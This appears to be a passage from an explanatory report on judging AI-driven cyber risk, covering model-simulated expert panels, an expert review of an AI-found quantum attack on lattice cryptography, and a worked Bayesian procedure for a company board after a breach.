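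Lorenz and Fritz checked the method on three sets of hacking tests with known results. They hid one AI system's success rate, showed the panel the other systems' results and descriptions of the systems, and asked it to estimate the missing figure. For panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The panels also used the information they received. On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative without the names and descriptions, and above 0.85 with them.

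On another test, BountyBench, much of the panels' success came from knowing the type of task. The average result for each type alone gave a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.92 and 0.94 for the two panels.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall. If the true success rates are 10%, 20% and 40%, estimates of 30%, 40% and 60% correlate perfectly with them, although each is 20 points too high. The panels' estimates were close to the true rates on these tests. But a hospital wants to know how many criminals will attack it, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do, and the tests don't measure any of these. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledged that their checks "cannot validate estimates on ultimate quantities of interest." The checks can reveal that a method is unreliable, but a method that passes them may still be wrong about real harm.

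In one comparison with human experts, the models' estimates differed from a human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, while two human panels differed from each other by about 17. The smaller gap is reassuring about the models, but human panels that far apart can't both be close to the truth. Murray and colleagues found less agreement between models and humans. Their simulated experts matched the humans on probabilities but often predicted a much smaller increase in quantities such as the number of attacks, and were more certain of their answers. Five roles played by one model probably share many of its errors, so their agreement deserves less weight than agreement among five separately trained people.

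### How cryptographers handled a frightening result

Panels can also help interpret a single alarming discovery. In November 2026, rumors spread for two weeks that AI had broken the encryption that protects banking and private messages. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that some people on social media falsely claimed that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, had been broken. The discovery was actually about lattice cryptography, which hides information in problems about high-dimensional grids. Two US standards use it to resist future quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice problem behind those standards.

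Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 specialists, on November 16, two weeks before publishing them on November 30. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released the same day as the results, found that the new attack would take vastly more computation against the standards than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond anyone's reach. Even against the weakest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The result matters mainly because it implies that enlarging these systems in a certain way adds less security than cryptographers had believed.

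CIRG took the finding seriously and expected the attack to improve soon. It said the key question was whether improvements would make the standards easier to break in practice. It advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the strongest version they could use, combine different kinds of encryption and make each part easy to replace. Those precautions make sense whether or not the attack improves.

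To address selective observation, the panel also asked AI laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Anthropic had already reported some of this. Its model had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system, and three of the four papers supported the security of lattice cryptography. News coverage focused on the fourth. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda argued that the result should, if anything, increase confidence in the standards, because laboratories were evidently examining them and this was the best attack they had found. How much confidence it should add depends on how hard they looked, which is part of what the panel asked them to report.

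The panel's existence also caused some alarm. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts how the panel's new website, which listed eminent members and promised a statement, fed the speculation. People had some reason to infer that something serious had happened, since experts are more likely to form such a group when it has. Announcing the panel months earlier, before there was anything to assess, would have avoided the problem.

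On December 3, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it still told organizations to adopt those standards faster. The urgency came largely from a separate finding. A day earlier, three US agencies had announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's NCSC confirmed that this finding was valid and separate from Anthropic's (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

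None of these agencies named the methods that the discoveries affect. Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's stated confidence seemed to cover only the published lattice results. Anyone who concluded on November 30 that AI posed no threat to encryption would have had to reconsider within two days. Outsiders could see exactly what CIRG had and had not judged safe because it published its reasoning, but the agencies' brief statements left them guessing about the more important discoveries. The episode wasn't an experiment, so we can't know how much worse the confusion would have been without the panel.

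### A procedure for a company after a breach

Companies can adopt similar habits, even though they can't convene 21 cryptographers. Suppose that criminals break into a logistics company in an industry group of 40 similar firms. The figures in this example are invented.

The directors begin with what they believed before the breach. If nobody wrote it down, each director should reconstruct it privately before reading the investigators' report, because people who know an outcome tend to misremember what they expected. On average, they thought there was a 40% chance that AI had shifted the balance toward attackers. To make this testable, they agree that a shift would mean serious breaches at 15% of companies like theirs each year instead of 10%.

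The directors then separate their company's weaknesses from the general balance between offense and defense. An auditor finds a server that nobody had patched for five months, which would have let the intruders in with or without AI. The company should patch the server immediately and assume until then that its own risk is high. But the breach is now almost useless as evidence about AI, so the directors leave it out of their count.

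Next they look for evidence the breach has led them to overlook. They check the company's logs for how many attempts its defenses blocked this year and last. If attempts doubled and no larger share got through, attackers have become more active, but each attempt is no more likely to succeed. The industry group reports four serious breaches among the other 39 companies, so 35 had none.

Each breach multiplies the odds that the balance has shifted by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, and each quiet company multiplies them by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. For four breaches and 35 quiet companies, the directors get a likelihood ratio of 0.68. The investigators also suspect that AI ran part of the intrusion, because the intrusion moved so fast. The directors judge this only 1.2 times as likely if the balance has shifted as if it hasn't, since skilled people can also work fast and criminals may use AI without gaining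 much from it.

| Evidence the directors count | Likelihood ratio | Belief that AI has shifted the balance |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 40% |
| Only their own breach | 1.5 | 50% |
| All 40 companies, including their own | 1.03 | 41% |
| The other 39 companies | 0.68 | 31% |
| The other 39, and the signs of AI in their own breach | 0.82 | 35% |

A director who assigns the signs of AI a ratio of 3 instead of 1.2 would end at 58%. The two sides can then argue about that one number, ideally with an investigator present. They should agree on it before calculating the result, or they may choose whichever ratio supports what they already think.

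The answer depends on an accurate count of breaches. If two of the 35 companies with no known breach had hidden one, the fourth row would be 54% instead of 31%. Reports from an insurer or a regulator are therefore better than a search of the news. Four breaches through the same supplier's software should also count for less than four unrelated ones.

Finally, the directors set a date to score their new belief. They might forecast whether at least six of the 40 companies will suffer a serious breach in the next year. Someone who puts the chance of a shift at 35% should give this about a 33% chance, and someone who puts it at 90% should give it about 53%. Their Brier scores will be 0.11 and 0.28 if it doesn't happen, and 0.45 and 0.22 if it does. One year's scores can't show who was right, but a few years' scores would at least reveal a director who is always too alarmed or always too calm.

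Some parts of this procedure are better tested than others. Training that includes base rates and averaging has improved forecasts in randomized trials, while the case for auditing the company first rests on the logic of probability. People in the forecasting tournaments had months to think, and their jobs didn't depend on the answer. A CISO whose job is at risk may want to blame AI for the breach, so someone else should supply the figures.

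### Could less alarm mean complacency?

Most sensible repairs don't depend on what the board believes about AI, which partly answers security staff who may worry that a board that decides it was too alarmed will also cut its defenses. Suppose that a breach would cost the logistics company $10 million and that better patching would halve the chance of one. If AI hasn't shifted the balance toward attackers, patching would cut the yearly risk from 10% to 5% and save an average of $500,000 a year. If AI has shifted it, the saving would be $750,000. At a cost of $200,000, the company should go ahead either way. At $650,000, directors should approve the work if they put the chance of a shift at 90%, but not if they put it at 35%. The belief matters only for expensive decisions like this, where overestimating the threat would take money from something else.

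The experimental evidence on complacency is reassuring but limited. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* reports that trained students in the racing study made better decisions, which is evidence against the idea that such training makes people overcorrect. But withdrawing from the race was both the correct choice and the cautious one. The training also made students less confident in their answers, so it may have made them more cautious in general. A better test would add a case in which the frightening option was safe.

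A more serious danger is that base rates can go out of date while AI is improving quickly. Last year's breach rate is a poor guide to what criminals will do with a model nobody had then. The 10% and 15% in the example could both be too low within months, so the directors should also track how well new models perform on hacking tests and revise both figures when those results jump. They should also treat lucky escapes as warnings and record which controls failed, instead of just counting another blocked attack.

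The timing of a review matters as much as the arithmetic. A board that reviews its beliefs only after a breach does so when it is most alarmed, and never examines the confidence that builds up between breaches. It should review them on a fixed date each year, following the same steps even if nobody has attacked the company.
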